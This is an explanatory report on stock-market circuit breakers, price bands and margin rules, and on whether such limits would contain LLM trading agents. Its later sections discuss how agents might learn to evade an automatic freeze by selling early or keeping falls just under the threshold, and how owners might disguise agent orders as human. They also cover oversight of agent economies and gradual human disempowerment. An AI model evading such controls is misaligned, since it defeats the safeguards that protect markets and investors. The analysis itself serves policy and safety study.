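US price bands for single shares follow the market, so a steady fall like that of the share losing $1 a minute never reaches them. Even a large company's share that loses 1.5% every minute can fall 20% in 15 minutes and 60% in an hour without a pause. The five-minute average stays about 4% above the current price, and the wait for a 1% move before each update adds almost another 1% to the gap, so the lower band stays just below the market.

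Real prices rarely fall so smoothly, and one sudden drop on top of the slide would reach the band. But no automatic US rule halts trading in a single share because of its total fall since the previous day's close, as the market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough.

Traders can also push the reference price. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), it is the arithmetic mean of eligible trades, so a sale of 100 shares counts as much as a sale of 100,000. Suppose a small company's shares trade ten times in five minutes at $100, which puts the lower band at $90. Once the buyers at $100 have gone, somebody makes 30 sales of 100 shares each at $96. The average drops to $97 and the lower band to $87.30. The seller has given up $12,000, compared with selling at $100, and the price can now fall further before it reaches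 the band. Doing this deliberately is illegal, but the formula produces the same band whether the seller is a manipulator or a nervous investor.

### Thresholds scaled to volatility

A fixed percentage means different things in calm and turbulent markets. The table sets the earlier random-walk figures for South Korea's 8% threshold beside those for a threshold that an exchange sets each day at three times the current standard deviation:

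| Daily standard deviation | How often the price touches a fixed 8% limit | Scaled limit | How often the price touches the scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Once in 16,000 days | 6% | Once in 370 days |
| 3% | Once in 130 days | 9% | Once in 370 days |
| 4% | Once in 22 days | 12% | Once in 370 days |

The scaled limit triggers equally often in every market, but it allows twice as large a fall in the most turbulent one. This makes sense for catching prices that are out of line with recent trading, but less sense for protecting borrowers who go bankrupt after losing 10%, because the limit loosens just when they need it.

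An exchange could also halt trading when volatility gets too high. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) compares this with the usual design, which halts trading when the price falls too far. Investors in the paper's model keep estimating the chance of a halt. Their estimates and the price affect each other, so the model solves for both together. With a trigger based on price, volatility rises as the price nears the threshold, and the price tends to move towards it, which is the magnet effect. The rise in volatility is smaller when the trigger is based on volatility.

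A plausible reason is that a falling price alone no longer brings the halt closer. An investor who sees the market down 6% has no fixed 7% limit to sell ahead of. But panic selling also raises volatility, so investors who fear a halt could still cause one. The trigger would also miss the share that loses 1.5% every minute, because identical falls have a standard deviation of zero. Lera and colleagues call their proposal a first step, and the evidence for it comes from a model rather than from use in a real market.

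Clearing houses have much more experience with limits that scale with volatility. A clearing house guarantees trades in futures and similar contracts, and it collects margin from both sides to cover likely losses. Margin limits the size of a position. Suppose a clearing house requires margin of three times the standard deviation of daily price changes. If the standard deviation is 2%, the margin is 6%, and a fund with $1 million can hold a position of $16.7 million. If the standard deviation rises to 6%, the margin rises to 18% and the fund can hold only $5.6 million. It has to sell two-thirds of its position even if it has lost no money. Those sales can make prices more volatile, which raises the margin again. Economists call such a requirement procyclical because it amplifies the swings it responds to.

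*Review of margining practices* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other standard-setting bodies, 2022) estimates that initial margin at clearing houses rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020. Some of the increase reflected changes in what traders held, and margin was only one of several reasons investors sold even government bonds for cash that month. A fixed margin would also have been risky. If it had stayed at 6% when prices could easily move that much in a day, one bad day could have used up a trader's whole deposit and left the clearing house with the loss.

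EU rules let clearing houses reduce the swing in requirements by collecting at least 25% extra in quiet times and drawing on that buffer when requirements rise. In the example, the buffer would cover an increase in the standard deviation from 2% to 2.5%, but not to 6%.

People can also trade to change the result of a volatility formula. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, is calculated from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading jumped at the time of day when VIX contracts settle, but only in the options used in the formula, as manipulation would produce. If an exchange used a volatility measure to decide when to halt trading, some traders would have a similar reason to try to move it.

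### Hidden and random thresholds

Deutsche Börse, which runs the main German share market, uses two price ranges for each share. A dynamic range follows the last traded price, and a static range surrounds the last auction price. If an order would trade outside either range, a volatility interruption begins and the share moves to an auction, which ends at a random moment after a minimum time. The exchange has not traditionally disclosed the widths of the ranges.

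The random ending discourages bluffing. Suppose the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in a 30-second window, and a trader posts a large buy order to push up the expected price, meaning to cancel it. If the trader cancels ten seconds into the window, there is a one-in-three chance that the auction has already ended and the trader has bought the shares. Cancelling before the window opens avoids that risk but gives other traders time to react.

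MiFID II, the main EU law on trading venues, was amended in 2024 to require venues to publish the circumstances that lead them to halt or constrain trading and the principles behind their main technical parameters. Venues report the parameters themselves to their national regulator. A venue can therefore explain how it chooses a range without telling traders that the range is, say, 4%.

Unlike a secret threshold, a random one lets the exchange publish the odds without revealing the threshold itself. But the choice of odds matters. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a 4% and a 6% fall. When the market is down 4.9%, the next 0.1% has a 9% chance of causing a halt. At 5.9%, the chance is 100%, so traders have as much reason to rush as they would near a fixed limit.

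To avoid this, an exchange could give every further 0.1% fall beyond 4% the same 5% chance of causing a halt, so that no single price would be the trigger. But the market would then have about a 5% chance of falling 10% without a halt, so the exchange could no longer guarantee a halt at a set point, as a fixed limit does. It could add a fixed final threshold at 10%, but traders would then have a reason to rush to trade as the market neared it.

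There is little evidence that any of this reduces crowding in practice. In Clapham's European data, trading slowed before interruptions whether or not the venue disclosed its limits, so there was no rush for secrecy to prevent. Secrecy might help more where a halt lasts all day.

### When repeated adjustment settles

Formulas and review committees both set new limits based on the behavior of traders who were responding to the previous limit. Suppose a bank resets a trading desk's limit every quarter to 10% above the desk's largest position in the previous quarter. If the desk always fills its limit, the limit grows by 10% a quarter and more than doubles in two years, even though nobody decided the desk should take more risk.

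In a simple model, a threshold *t* leads to a new threshold

*t*′ = *a* + *r*·*t*.

Here *r* is how much the new threshold changes when the old one changes by one unit, and *a* is the part of the new threshold that doesn't depend on the old one. A threshold of *a*/(1 − *r*) stays the same when it is revised. Each revision multiplies the distance from this value by *r*, so the threshold converges only if |*r*| is below 1. The desk that always fills its limit has *r* = 1.1. If its largest position were instead $20 million plus half the limit, *r* would be 0.55, and the limit would settle at about $49 million from any starting point.

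The value of *r* can also be negative. Suppose a narrow price limit makes traders crowd towards it, and prices become jumpier. An exchange that sets the limit from recent volatility then widens it, prices calm down, and the exchange narrows it again. In every row of this table, 8% is the threshold that reproduces itself:

| *r* | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
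| 0.5 | 10% | 9% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 7% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| −1.2 | 10% | 5.6% | 10.9% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 10.4% | 10.9% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more general result about models that change the behaviour they predict. In its setup, a rule-maker repeatedly picks the best rule for the data that the last rule produced. The rules converge if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the rule changes, γ measures how sharply the rule-maker's loss curves upwards around the best rule, and β measures how fast the slope of that loss can change. If people respond more strongly, the rules may never settle.

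A rule that settles may not be a good one. The trading desk's $49 million comes from the desk's habits and the bank's 10% margin, not from how much the bank can afford to lose. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable rule, which works best for the behaviour it produces, from the rule that would do best once everyone has responded. They show that the two are close when behaviour shifts only a little.

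Smaller steps can remove some of the instability. If the exchange moves only halfway to each new threshold, an *r* of −1.2 becomes −0.1, and the limit goes from 10% to 7.8% and then to 8.0%. Half-steps don't help when *r* is 1.2, because they only reduce it to 1.1. A limit that keeps rising needs a constraint that traders can't move, such as a ceiling based on the bank's capital.

### Sixteen years of revising the US rules

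People revise limits far more slowly than formulas do, though the first response to the Flash Crash was quick:

| Date | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Trial of circuit breakers for S&P 500 shares | About 5 weeks after the Flash Crash |
| April 2011 | Exchanges file Limit Up-Limit Down | 11 months |
| May 2012 | SEC approves it as a pilot | 2 years |
| April 2013 | It starts operating | 2 years 11 months |
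| July 2016 | Exchanges change how they set the day's first reference price | 11 months after the August 2015 crash |
| April 2019 | SEC makes the plan permanent | Almost 9 years after the Flash Crash |

The trial could start quickly because it was crude. It paused a share after a 10% move in five minutes and had no price band to prevent bad trades. The delay in 2016 is harder to defend, since skewed reference prices had caused many needless halts in one morning and could have done so again at any time.

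Much of the later activity on the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan changed little. The SEC's 2026 order on overnight price bands lists 26 earlier releases about the plan, none of them issued between October 2020 and September 2024. Two were issued in 2025, but the LULD Plan Operating Committee reports no substantive amendments that year.

One part of the plan adjusts itself. Every January and July, the exchanges work out which exchange-traded products trade more than $2 million a day on average, and those get the tighter bands, except for leveraged products, which never do. According to State Street's *SEC Amendment 23 to NMS Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, the exchanges wanted to update this test, but the SEC rejected the amendment after nearly eleven months.

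The committee also reviews the whole plan every year. It counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, up 29% from 2024, and 10,763 trading pauses, up 22%. Only 11% of limit states led to a pause, so most of the price moves that reached a band reversed or cleared within 15 seconds. The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration, but its figures support that only weakly. They count how often the bands acted, which doesn't show how often the bands should have acted, and they would miss a stock that fell a long way while staying inside its band.

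### Stale prices overnight

The exchanges began overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). For this session they returned to fixed price bands. The newest price used to calculate the bands is from 7:45 p.m., so it is more than eight hours old by 4 a.m., and on Sunday nights it dates from Friday.

Two days after the exchanges filed the plan in May, *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* (Clancy, 2026) reported open questions about circuit breakers. Nobody sent the SEC a formal comment before it approved the bands in August. But in September, participants at an SEC roundtable warned that the restrictions could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values, according to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026).

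The best evidence on stale reference prices comes from *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), a white paper by MEMX, an exchange operator that also supplies the technology for Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue. The paper examines the session that ended on Monday 7 April 2025, after a weekend of worry about tariffs. Nvidia traded between $83.66 and $87.98, which was 5% to 10% below its reference price from Friday evening. Tesla traded 7% to 12% below its own. Both shares were well below their reference prices even at their highest that night, so more than half of each share's largest gap came from the old reference price.

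A static band therefore has to be wide, which lets through more mistakes. Nvidia's reference price was about $93, so a 20% band would have allowed trades down to about $74, though the market never fell below $83. A band 5% either side of $86 would have covered every trade that night and blocked anything below $81.70.

Most stocks trade too little overnight for a moving band to work. Griffiths found that among stocks that traded overnight in April and May 2025, the median total was only 288 shares, worth $8,465. An average of so few trades would be easy to distort. SIFMA's *Building the Roadmap to 24/7 Trading* (2026) reports that about 100 securities account for roughly 90% of overnight volume, and only 174 stocks traded every night over five months.

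Griffiths proposes keeping a static reference price for thinly traded shares, with a band of 10% for large companies and 20% for others. Heavily traded shares would get a moving reference price, which might update after a certain value of shares had traded instead of after a set time. Updating by value would also make the manipulation described above more expensive, because small trades would no longer be enough to move the band.

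The static design does have one strength. It uses two reference prices, so a strange trade just before 7:45 p.m. can widen the band but can't exclude prices that the official close would have allowed. It protects cheap shares much less because, to avoid bands only a few cents wide, the exchanges set a minimum of $3 on either side for shares that close at $1 or more, and $1 for cheaper ones. A $5 share can therefore trade anywhere from $2 to $8, and a $2 share has no lower limit.

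The exchanges plan to replace the present bands with sliding ones in late 2027. According to their filing with the SEC, a band would move when a price had been stuck at its edge for long enough, and the percentages might be lower. They plan to choose the new percentages using data from the first year, but those data will come from a market that already has a limit. They had the same problem when they estimated how often the present bands would matter. Blue Ocean rejects orders more than 20% from its reference price, so its records contain no trades beyond that limit. The exchanges instead counted trades beyond 18%, assuming that orders held back by the limit would show up as a cluster just inside it.

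### What needs to move quickly

The case for fast adjustment is strongest for the reference price, because news can make it wrong within minutes. How often it can safely update depends on the volume of trading behind it. A price based on millions of dollars of trades can update every 30 seconds, but one based on 288 shares is better left unchanged until more shares trade.

The percentage band around the reference price can change much more slowly than the reference price itself. Some of the pressure to widen bands in a crisis comes from stale reference prices, as it did for Nvidia, and disappears once those prices are updated. Scaling the percentage with volatility also makes sense for catching mistaken trades. Scaling margins with volatility can force sales in a crisis, so the formula needs a buffer and a cap on how fast margins can rise, and somebody has to hold enough capital to cover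 the shortfall until margins catch up.

At least one limit should not move with the market. Deutsche Börse combines a dynamic range with a static one, which catches both sudden jumps and slow slides, whereas US rules for single shares have only a dynamic range during the day. If US exchanges added a pause at 20% below the previous close, it would take about 15 minutes to halt trading in the share that loses 1.5% a minute. On days when bad news justified a larger fall, the pause would only add one auction.

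People have to decide what the limit should cover, because no formula can determine that. A band computed every 30 seconds during the day didn't apply to trades at midnight until people wrote a rule for them. Such changes don't have to be fast if people make them before the new activity starts. The SEC, for example, approved the overnight bands four months ahead.

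## Would limits of this kind contain AI agents?

AI agents have started trading shares, while regulators are still deciding whether the agents need their own limits. An agent here is a program built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one.

So far, financial firms mostly keep their agents under supervision. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. It also reports that 46% had agents that acted within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that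 trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster than large ones. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, had reported more than 150,000 agent trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). That number doesn't show how much the agents trade or how much freedom their owners give them.

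### How agents differ from older trading programs

An older trading program follows rules that its owner can read, but LLM traders have no clear rules or objective function, as Lopez Lira points out in *Can large language models trade?*. Their owners therefore have to test them to find out what they do when prices crash.

Agents with different owners may also behave alike, because many of them run on the same few models and read the same news. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, *n* of them are worth

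*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two forecasters' errors. The figure of 1.4 then implies a ρ of about 0.68, and even a million such forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

A market of similar traders can still be stable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put LLM agents into an experimental market where human players tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The agents usually traded close to the asset's true value, so prices stayed closer to that value than they do with people. But the agents' final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests that when the agents make a mistake, fewer traders will take the opposite position.

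Agents can also search for new strategies. An older program can exploit a gap in a rule only after somebody has noticed the gap, whereas an agent could find it by experimenting or reading the exchange's rulebook.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested what happens when many similar agents trade the same share. They first measured how three language models (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini for short) handle a holding of 300 shares. Each model received descriptions of recent prices and the holding's profit or loss, and half the descriptions included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, and the sales were nearly always of the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money, while Gemini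 bought after some falls and sold after others.

The simulation covers an hour of trading in one stock, worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, buying or selling with the measured probabilities. The market also has value traders, who know what the stock is worth and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

The value traders' rule explains many of the results. If a program sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying 200 a second, which happens at $97.50. Wang and Saxena ran a program that sold at this rate, 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the price fell by 2.6%. A program that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes caused a 9.2% fall, about the size of the Flash Crash.

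Together, 400 agents also held 120,000 shares. After a false headline, DeepSeek's agents sold nearly all of them within four minutes, or about 470 a second. By the same arithmetic, the price should have fallen by about $6. It fell by an average of 9.6%, largely because each agent sold all its shares in a single order, and because in this market each sale moves the price more when prices are volatile. The price fell by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used, and in roughly nine out of ten runs with 200. Splitting each agent's sale into four orders prevented falls of that size in every run with 200 agents, but did not prevent the crash with 400.

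DeepSeek's agents also made other crashes worse, because they sell when prices fall. The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 of them:

| Safeguard | False headline | Program sells 120,000 shares | Program sells 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
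| Hard limits on each agent's holding and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

### Why the safeguards performed so differently

Wang and Saxena ran the false headline 300 times with Limit Up-Limit Down, half of them with 200 agents and half with 400, and the rule never paused trading. The agents' sales lowered the five-minute average that the rule's price band follows. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $91.80 in four minutes, the average ends at about $96.70 and the lower edge of the band at about $91.90. The agents run out of shares just as the price reaches the band, so little selling remains to hold it there for the 15 seconds that a pause requires. In the 2010-sized crash, the rule did pause trading, about twice per run, but it removed only about half of the extra fall that the agents caused.

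The automatic freeze stops agents from sending orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within one minute. It acts without waiting for a language model's output, but its sensitivity probably matters as much as its speed. It triggers when the price falls in one minute by three times the normal standard deviation of one-minute changes. That is roughly 0.2% in this market, compared with 5% for the price band. An exchange could hardly halt all traders that readily, but the freeze is tolerable because it applies only to the agents, and value traders can keep buying. It still causes false alarms, because the agents' own trades can be enough to trigger it. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

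The hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. They work well against agents that sell because prices have fallen, since most of those sales would come after the agent had lost a lot. They are less effective against the false headline, because agents sell on the news before they have lost anything. The price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of the false-headline runs.

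A common stop-loss order also acts at a 3% loss, but it sells the holding instead of stopping the agent. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses of more than half the price. The first few stop-loss sales set off others, as the E-mini's stop orders did in 2010. Each share sold in this market lowers the price by at least 0.04 cents, so selling 120,000 shares almost at once lowers it by at least $48. The other 50 shocks were probably those that combined the smaller program with Luna's agents, which ignore prices, because the price then fell only 2.6%, short of the threshold. The freeze couldn't prevent the collapses because stop-loss sales bypassed it.

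These limits also worked with faster agents. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%. With the freeze and the hard limits together, the fall stayed at 9.2%.

The simulation probably makes waiting look safer than it is, because its value traders always know the right price and keep buying as the price falls. In a real crash, many buyers withdraw. The value traders' knowledge also weakens another of Wang and Saxena's results, that the safeguards help investors even when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena cut the share's real value by 8% and found that agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below the new value, while agents with safeguards did not. Real traders would need time to work out the new value, but the simulated value traders knew it immediately.

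The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on how deep the market for the share is. The original market was fairly thin, since $12 million of sales moved the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and react at about the same time. When each agent ran on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the original market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%.

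Each agent's sale is worth only about $30,000, so it would pass a check on single orders. But a large broker could limit the total that its own customers are selling.

Developers may not build these limits unless they are required to. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that works without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of that code enforced, outside the model, a limit on losses or holdings. One paper described a stop-loss that was missing from its code, much like Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit. These are research prototypes, and a US broker would still have to run its own checks on any orders they sent.

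### Agents that could learn the limits

Fixed probabilities determined what the simulated agents did, so none of them could learn about the safeguards. In a further check, Luna made each decision afresh for ten minutes after the headline, but each was a separate request, so it couldn't build up experience. The simulation therefore tests limits against agents that react alike, and to some extent against faster agents, but not against agents that adapt.

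An agent that knew about the freeze would have reason to sell before it began, because the first few sellers get nearly $100 and everybody else has to wait ten minutes. Owners might therefore give their agents standing instructions to sell immediately on bad news, and orders that now take four minutes to arrive could all arrive within a second. The freeze would then start too late, in the worst case after the price had fallen by $48. A price band is less vulnerable because it acts before each trade.

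An agent could instead keep each minute's fall just below the threshold. With enough shares to sell, it could push the price down by 0.2% a minute, or more than 10% in an hour. This way round the freeze is less worrying because slow selling gives buyers time to respond.

Experiments in which trading agents can learn to deal with a trading halt or a price limit are hard to find. *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) comes fairly close. It simulates a market whose traders use reinforcement learning to decide how much to rely on a share's underlying value and how much on its recent trend. They learn to forecast prices and choose when to trade, but not how to deal with a limit.

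Central banks have started a project that might eventually help. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes plans to compare these agents with rule-based ones and to study how they respond to constraints over time, what makes them behave alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. BIS lists the project as ongoing, and its page gives no results. The project is about how agents divide money between investments, so it may not show what they do in the minutes before a halt.

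Researchers could test directly whether agents learn to sell ahead of a trading halt. They could let agents trade through thousands of simulated days with a halt at, say, a 5% fall, then move the halt to 7% without telling them. If the agents had learned to sell ahead of the limit, they would at first keep selling heavily just before 5%, then shift their selling towards 7% as they learned. The time this shift took would show how long a new threshold works before agents adapt to it.

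### Making speed matter less

Rule-makers could also change how the market works so that agents gain less from harmful behaviour. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that training agents to behave well may not be enough if the market's rules reward bad behaviour.

One of their examples is the race for speed. Many exchanges process orders one at a time, and at each price the earliest order goes first. Suppose a dealer is offering to buy a share at $100 when news cuts its value to $99. The first trader to reach the exchange can sell to the dealer and make $1, even if the trader's order arrives only a millionth of a second before the dealer's cancellation.

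A frequent batch auction collects all the orders that arrive during a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous. The dealer has until the end of the interval to cancel, and people who want to sell must compete on price. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this design in 2015. Inverso and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that prices no longer adjust continuously.

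Batches that short would do almost nothing about the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The agents' orders took four minutes to arrive, and the crash happened because nearly all of them were orders to sell. A batch lasting several minutes would give buyers time to gather, but trading would then be a series of halts, each ending in an auction. Agents could also learn new tactics for batch auctions, such as waiting until the last moment of the interval to reveal an order.

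Inverso and colleagues also want designers to describe a market's rules precisely enough to prove, for example, that trades always respect the order of priority, whatever the agents do. This resembles the guarantees that engineers can give for shields around learning programs. But proofs about the rules alone can't show whether agents will find it profitable to delay their orders or withdraw from trading. Simulations can explore that, though they cover only a sample of what might happen. Inverso and colleagues offer an argument but no experiments, so it is unclear how much their approach would help.

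### Circuit breakers for economies of agents

Agents may soon do business with one another far beyond share trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers networks in which specialised agents hire each other. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Such a network could do things that none of its members could do alone, and might reach human-level general ability before any single system does.

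One proposal combines four layers of defence: market rules, safety measures in each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The layers give strong protection only if they mostly fail for different reasons. That condition is hard to meet if the monitoring tools run on the same models as the agents.

Circuit breakers would belong among the market rules, but an economy of agents has no single obvious quantity for them to measure. They might track how much each agent spends, how many other agents it hires, or how fast the number of transactions grows. They could also act in tiers. The first threshold might slow each agent's spending, the second might block new contracts, and the third might cut the agents off from outside systems. A false alarm at the first threshold would then do little harm. China's circuit breaker is a warning against setting the thresholds close together. Agents could also shift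 to activity that the breakers didn't measure.

Thresholds are least suited to dangers that build gradually. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a network might acquire general ability without any clear moment when this happens, and suggest that monitors track how fast its abilities are growing as well as whether they have passed a threshold.

They also propose insulating the agents' market from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. People would check agents' code, payments and messages before these affected anything outside. This could close many routes to harm at once, but it would also remove much of the benefit of agents. Breeden thinks relying on a person to approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. Agents that trade through retail brokers are already outside any such barrier.

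### What the Bank of England proposes

The Bank of England has moved from describing these risks to considering limits on agents. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. The committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged in its *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI that risk management within firms and regulation of individual firms could help control AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see" and said it was running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

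In June, Breeden went further and raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a research question, not yet a policy. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, as Popowicz (2026) reported for Central Banking. Hall warned in November that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups. The committee still thinks agents have limited use in the most important financial functions, and wants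 safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, Business Quarter reports.

A market-wide guardrail shouldn't depend on finding a faulty model. The committee recognises that agents could cause trouble even when each one works as intended. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, DeepSeek's agents deepened crashes by selling losing holdings when their prices kept falling, as many human investors do. A safeguard against such selling has to act on prices or total sales.

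If the guardrail stops only agents, as the freeze in the simulation does, exchanges must also tell which orders come from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. An agent's owner who wanted to keep trading through a freeze would have a reason to pass the agent's orders off as a person's.

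### Does AI add much to the old risks?

A sceptic could reply that regulators already know these risks from older trading programs. In 2013, according to Wang and Saxena, a false report from a news agency's hacked Twitter account briefly cut share values by $136 billion because automated systems acted on it within minutes. Their simulated crash doesn't need a language model either, since a one-line program that sells everything on bad news would produce much the same result. The remedies are familiar too. US brokers must already block orders above pre-set limits, and EU trading firms must have a way to cancel all their outstanding orders.

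The sceptic is largely right about what happens in the simulation. AI matters more because it lets people who could never have written a trading program run an agent, so thousands of small accounts might react together without any one firm being responsible. AI may also shorten the time it takes to find a way round a limit, though the simulation provides no evidence about that. The existing safeguards may need little more than wider coverage and tighter thresholds if agents are poor at finding such ways, but a threshold that once lasted for years might need replacing within weeks if they are good at it.

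### Authority without much influence

Even limits that held perfectly would leave another problem. Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. These institutions have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work and take part in them. As AI takes over that work, the institutions need people less. People could then keep their votes, property and official positions but have less and less effect on what happens.

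People who only set limits could end up in this position, because a limit rules out some outcomes and lets somebody else choose among the rest. Suppose a bank lets agents run all its lending, under a rule that stops new loans if losses pass 2% a year. The directors can change the 2% whenever they like, but the agents decide which firms grow and which close. If after ten years nobody at the bank can assess a loan, the directors can't easily judge whether 2% is still sensible. They could switch the agents off, but then the bank would stop lending.

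This decline in human influence would never trigger the safeguard, because losses could stay below 2% throughout. Adding a limit on the share of loans that agents may decide would preserve more human influence than tightening the limit on losses, because some staff would still have to decide loans and so would stay in practice.

The concern hardly applies to limits that take over only briefly. A reactor's protection system acts alone for half an hour, and people make the other important decisions about the plant. A price band blocks some trades, and investors choose among the rest. The concern depends on how many of the decisions inside a limit people still make. In finance they still make most of them, since only 2% of surveyed firms give agents broad autonomy.

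People could also lose influence when limits are revised. Breeden suggests that central banks use agents to combine data on the financial system and generate scenarios of how it could go wrong. Such tools may well spot dangers that people would miss. But if officials can't check the results themselves, the agents will in practice help decide where the limits on agents should be.

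## What is left for people to do after a limit acts?

Suppose a guardrail of the kind the Bank of England is considering stopped every AI agent in a market within a second. People would still have to find out what had gone wrong, decide when the agents could trade again and at what starting price, deal with customers the stop had hurt, and consider changing the rule.

The Bank of England and the FCA discuss such problems with financial firms in the AI Consortium. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe four steps that one workshop proposed for handling failures of AI systems. A firm would identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. An automatic limit saves time by containing the failure before anyone has diagnosed it, but investigators will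 later need a record of what the system was doing when it stopped.

How much people need to know before a restart depends on what stopped. After a sharp price fall, traders only have to agree on a new price, which they can do through an auction without knowing the cause. In 2010, the E-mini market reopened after a five-second pause, although regulators took months to explain the crash. A faulty program, however, will repeat its error when it restarts. If Knight Capital's router had restarted automatically after a five-minute pause, it would have resumed building up unwanted positions. It is therefore reasonable to restart a market on a timer, but a person should restart a program.

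People still need to decide how to handle some consequences case by case, as Binance did when it compensated customers after the October 2025 crash. Exchanges may also cancel trades made at freak prices just before a halt. Changing the rule can wait until markets are calmer, and in the US it usually has.

### What happens after a trading pause

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the five-minute pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. These details come from the working-paper version, Hautsch and Horvath (2017). Nasdaq had 1,513 of these pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, and 195 had enough trading before and after for precise measurement. They compared how trading changed over the hour before and the hour after each pause with how it changed over the same periods around 1,755 earlier price moves. In those earlier cases, between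 January 2009 and May 2010, the same shares had moved by more than 5% in five minutes, before the pauses existed.

Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as after the earlier price moves and stayed high for around 30 minutes. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was about 20% wider for the next hour, so trading cost more. Neither result suggests that the pauses calmed the market.

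The pauses did help traders find a new price. Hautsch and Horvath calculated the price at which the orders posted during a pause would have matched, and found that it settled quickly. More than half of these orders were still there when trading resumed, which suggests that most were serious. After price rises, the new price roughly held. After falls, prices recovered somewhat during the pause but tended to drop back once trading resumed. Traders also seemed more willing to bet against a sharp move when they knew a pause might protect them. Just before a pause, the quantity on offer near the current price was about 25% higher than in the comparison cases.

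A newer study, Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026), found that pauses do calm trading. It examined the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021, mainly at the morning opening. The exchange sets its limits in yen, so the same limit can be a different percentage of each share's price. A 30-yen limit, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen share. If both shares get similar news, the more expensive one is more likely to reach its limit, even if its price is no more volatile.

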